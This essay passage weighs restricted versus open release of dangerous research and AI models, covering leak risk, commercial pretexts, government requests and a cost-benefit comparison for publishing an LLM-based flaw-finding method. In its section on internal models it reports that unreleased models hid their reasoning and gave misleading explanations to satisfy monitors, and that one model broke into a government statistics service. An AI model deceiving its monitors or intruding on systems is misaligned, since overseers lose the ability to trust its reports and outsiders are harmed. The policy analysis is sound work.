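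Limiting access also favors rich countries. Anthropic chose large American firms for Project Glasswing, although people everywhere run software that attackers could target. In the H5N1 case, Fouchier's team had started from a virus that came from a patient in Indonesia. Under the redaction plan, scientists in Indonesia, where the virus was killing people, would have needed approval to read the full results. The chair of the American board replied that the board did not want the United States to dominate a global issue or to keep the information from people with a legitimate need for it. The reply was less convincing because no one had set up a way to get the information to those people.

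Leaks are a more practical objection. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a model is more likely to leak when more partners have it. Suppose each partner has an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking a model's weights. With 50 partners, the chance of a leak is about 5%, but with 1,000 it is 63%. A developer can avoid most of this risk by hosting the model instead of sharing the weights, though outsiders may still steal them. Information about the model can also leak. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, a data leak exposed drafts that described it as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities (The Decoder). Rivals could learn from the drafts what was possible, but the leak didn't let anyone use the model.

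A company may also restrict a model for commercial reasons and call it safety, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. According to the same drafts, Mythos was very expensive to run, and Anthropic was trying to make it more efficient before any general release. Both cost and safety were reasons for a small launch, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. Crootof proposes that researchers who withhold something explain what it can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise weak reasons.

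Letting a private company decide who deserves a powerful tool is also uncomfortable. Nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI, and the applicants they choose among may be their customers or competitors. Governments have started to take part in these decisions. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). An official request involves people who are responsible to the public, but an applicant who loses access because of it has no rule to read or appeal against.

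Formal rules can also restrict too much. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added software for breaking into computers to their list of controlled goods. Happe and colleagues describe how this hindered ordinary security work, such as telling a foreign company about a flaw. After researchers and companies protested, the countries narrowed the rule. Published criteria and an independent appeal would probably help rejected applicants more than moving the whole decision from a company to a government.

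The objections are strong enough that any restriction should have a stated reason and an end date. They don't show that open release is better when a result is dangerous, because people harmed by its misuse can't appeal the decision to release it.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also keep a model to itself. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory models without intending to release them (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). But it used Model 2 heavily, along with Mythos 5, to write code, generate data and carry out tasks autonomously.

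In November, Axios reported on disputes at Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models, citing more than two dozen sources. Some employees thought the models were too dangerous to release. In tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations that seemed intended to satisfy the people monitoring them (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to keep training new ones at all. Business Today mentions another option, offering the models only for business, scientific and mathematical uses.

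An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources were unnamed, so outsiders can't judge how common these worries were.

Anthropic's answer is right about misuse by criminals, because keeping a model internal stops them from signing up to use it. But a model's reach includes systems as well as people. A model with a few thousand users inside a company can affect millions of outsiders if it writes the company's code or can get onto the internet. The OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service had no public users.

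Limiting who can use a model doesn't address danger from the model's own behaviour, but this doesn't show that release would be any safer. A model that deceives its monitors would still do so after release, and outsiders could then misuse it too. The developer has to limit what such a model can do during training and internal use, or stop training it, because the danger arises before anyone chooses who gets access.

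Restricting a model to internal use also strengthens some of the other objections. Outsiders know only what the company tells them about the model, and only the company benefits from what it can do. If the company gave a few independent testers full access, they could find problems without a public release.

### The student and the well-known researcher

The student and the researcher can both use most of these methods for their way of finding software flaws, but the methods are worth very different amounts to them. On the earlier figures, each reader adds $10 of expected benefit and $5 of expected harm, and removing the parts that only an intruder needs costs $5,000 and halves the harm. Suppose also that either author could send the method privately to ten maintainers of widely used programs, and that each would prevent $15,000 of damage on average. (This figure is invented too, but a maintainer's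 repair protects everyone who uses the program.)

| Action | Net benefit for the student | Net benefit for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Post everything | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Post without the intruder's parts | −$3,500 | about $15 million |
| Tell ten maintainers privately | $150,000 | $150,000 |

For the student, telling ten of the right people does 150 times as much good as posting to 200 followers. For the researcher, telling them does only about 1% as much good as posting a redacted version, so the researcher should tell the maintainers first but still publish afterward. If waiting for the repairs halves the remaining misuse, it prevents another $2.5 million of expected harm from the researcher's post, but only $500 from the student's.

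While waiting, the researcher should not repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-2 by announcing a hacking method too dangerous to share. The researcher can establish the date by publishing a hash without describing the method. The student could make the same announcement with much less risk, because hardly anyone would read it.

The researcher could also release the program in stages, starting with a version that finds flaws but doesn't show how to exploit them. With so many readers, the researcher would probably get reports of problems within days. The student would learn much less from a trial with 200 people, and could get more useful advice by asking two or three experts to try the program.

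Trusted access is harder for both authors. They would have to run the program as a service to vet users and monitor what they do, which takes money and staff they may not have. But the method depends on a large language model, and the company that provides the model can do some of the vetting and monitoring. If the strongest models refuse such work for anyone who hasn't passed a check, most of the researcher's two million readers can't use the method at full strength. This protection is temporary, because Happe and colleagues report that small models, which people can run on their own machines, are becoming competitive at hacking.

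The same check could also stop the student from testing the method. A well-known researcher can probably get an invitation to a trusted-access programme by writing to someone at the company. The student may need a supervisor or an established maintainer to vouch for them, and the researcher could do that.
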